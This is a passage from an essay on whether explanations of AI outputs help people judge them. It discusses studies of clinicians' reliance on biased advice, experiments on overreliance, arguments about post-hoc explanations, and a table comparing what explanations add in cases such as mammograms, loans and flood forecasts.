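Biased advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. Explaining the biased advice improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have made no difference. Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist noticed that the software was relying on the wrong part of the image, but too few clinicians in this study noticed similar errors for the explanations to produce a clear benefit. The participants answered an online survey about people they would never treat and had no time to become familiar with the model, so a trained radiologist might do better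 with software she used every day.

The researchers measured whether clinicians reached the right diagnosis. Someone who measured only how often people accepted a system's advice could judge the same explanations very differently. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user gives the opposite answer whenever she rejects the system's. The table gives invented figures for four ways she might respond.

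| | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanation that makes every answer more persuasive | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Explanation that helps expose errors | 72 | 4 | 88 |
| No explanation, and she accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 70 answers to 88. It also raises the number of right decisions, because the system is usually right and she now rejects fewer of its answers. But she has become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation she accepted 75% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, and now she accepts 90% and 80%. She would have made more right decisions by accepting every answer unread. A researcher who reported only acceptance, or only right decisions, could present this as a success. Researchers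 have to count accepted errors separately to find out whether an explanation improves the match between acceptance and correctness.

Several experiments have found that explanations can persuade people even when the answer is wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In a preregistered 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. A contradiction in the chatbot's story about the station would have been more useful to the museum volunteer than two more fluent sentences.

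Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. If explanations make people trust wrong answers as well as right ones, this correlation is no reason to provide more of them. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Providing explanations made no significant difference to this result.

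Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI. They asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard, people accepted fewer of the system's mistakes if it also highlighted its route. Checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much easier than solving a hard maze. In easy mazes, the highlighting saved little work and didn't help in the same way.

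A heat map rarely makes checking so easy. If it highlights a corner of the image far from the patch of skin, the dermatologist has a reason to reject the diagnosis. If it highlights the patch, she has learnt little, because a wrong diagnosis may also be based on the patch. So a heat map can give a user reason to reject an output, but it usually can't confirm one, and a user who treats every sensible-looking heat map as confirmation will accept more mistakes.

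### Explanations that are doubtful or out of reach

An explanation can't supply even a defeater until someone has reason to think it is accurate. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes checking whether different methods produce the same explanation in comparable contexts, since agreement is a sign that the explanation reflects what the system did. But methods, like the flood officer's three models, may agree because they share a flaw. Masking tests, like those for the mammography heat map, would be a better check where they are possible.

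In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think it is largely a mistake to seek explanations that people construct after the fact to win users' trust. People often construct these by building a second, simpler model of an opaque one. If the second model matched the first completely, they argue, the first would no longer be a black box. So the second model must either misrepresent the first or be of unknown accuracy. They would rather have qualified experts verify a system's predictions and certify its performance, though they accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

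Their argument shows that an after-the-fact explanation can't be both simple and completely accurate, but people don't always need complete accuracy. Suppose a simple model of the lender's software predicts that the software would have accepted the applicant if she had owed £2,000 less. If the lender reruns her application with the lower debt and the prediction is right, she has learnt something true and useful about her case, even if the simple model is wrong about most other applicants.

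Sometimes an honest expert with an accurate account still can't get it across. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, represent explanation as a search. The person explaining knows N_R concepts, including the one the listener doesn't understand, and N_K of the others are familiar to the listener too. He tries one concept after another until he hits on a familiar one, and then builds a path from it to the new idea. If all his concepts are connected to each other, the expected number of attempts is

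N_R / (N_K + 1).

Suppose an explainer knows 1,000 concepts. If the listener shares 99 of them, the explainer should expect to make 10 attempts to find a shared one. If the listener shares only nine, the explainer should expect to make 100, too many for a doctor's consultation. Each failure also gives them both reason to think they have less in common than they had hoped, so they may reasonably give up even when a good starting point exists. Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who describes a medical AI system to a doctor through the mathematics of its training and never thinks to compare its combined decision trees to second opinions.

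They conclude that trust sometimes has to replace explanation. They also worry that a language model could win trust with facile explanations today and so reduce people's demand for real ones later. The formula probably exaggerates how long real explanations take, because a good teacher doesn't choose starting points at random. A listener who gives up can still go by the system's record instead of trusting the engineer.

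### The cases compared

For someone deciding what to believe, an explanation is one possible source of evidence, and often a poor one. It is most useful when testing has missed something or when it makes an output easy to check. Someone deciding whether to trust an organisation needs to know what it has committed to do and whether it keeps its commitments, and she can't learn either from an explanation of a neural network. The rejected loan applicant also has a claim to an honest account of why she was refused and to what Babic and colleagues call a justification, but this claim is separate from questions of belief and trust.

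Baron ended his interview with a broader worry that people already get into trouble by putting up with governments and corporations they can't understand. A society might decide to rely only on systems it understands, and accept some loss of efficiency, because that would be morally healthier. This would be a political reason to demand explanations even of systems with excellent records, but it wouldn't bear on whether any particular output was true. The table omits this reason and compares what each person in the earlier cases needs.

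| Case | Who has to accept what | Is belief enough? | Whom they need to trust | What an explanation would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | The radiologist accepts that a flagged woman has a raised chance of cancer | Yes, for a recall. Treatment also depends on a biopsy and on what the patient wants | The hospital and the certifiers, to keep checking the software | A defeater, if the software responded to something irrelevant |
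| Protein structure | The biologist accepts the predicted shape as a hypothesis | Yes, as far as the record supports it | The people who ran the tests | Ideas for experiments |
| Theorem with a Lean proof | The mathematician accepts that the theorem is true | Yes | An expert reader of the formal statement, if she can't read it herself | Nothing, as far as its truth is concerned |
| Chatbot's date | The volunteer accepts the date for her panel | Yes, but the chatbot's word is weak evidence | Whoever wrote the source she checks | Leads to follow up, such as a timetable |
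| Loan or parole score | The lender or parole board accepts the score, and the person it describes has to live with the result | No | Nobody, in order to have a right to reasons | Respect for that person, and a chance to find errors and contest them |
| Agent working overnight | The manager accepts that it will do nothing she would seriously object to | Yes, if her evidence covers its conduct and she limits what it can do | The company, to test each new version and report its faults | The cause of a fault, usually after the event |
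| Flood forecast | The officer accepts a warning as a reason to evacuate | Yes, once she has weighed the cost of a false alarm | The people who chose and ran the tests | A defeater, such as a jammed gauge |
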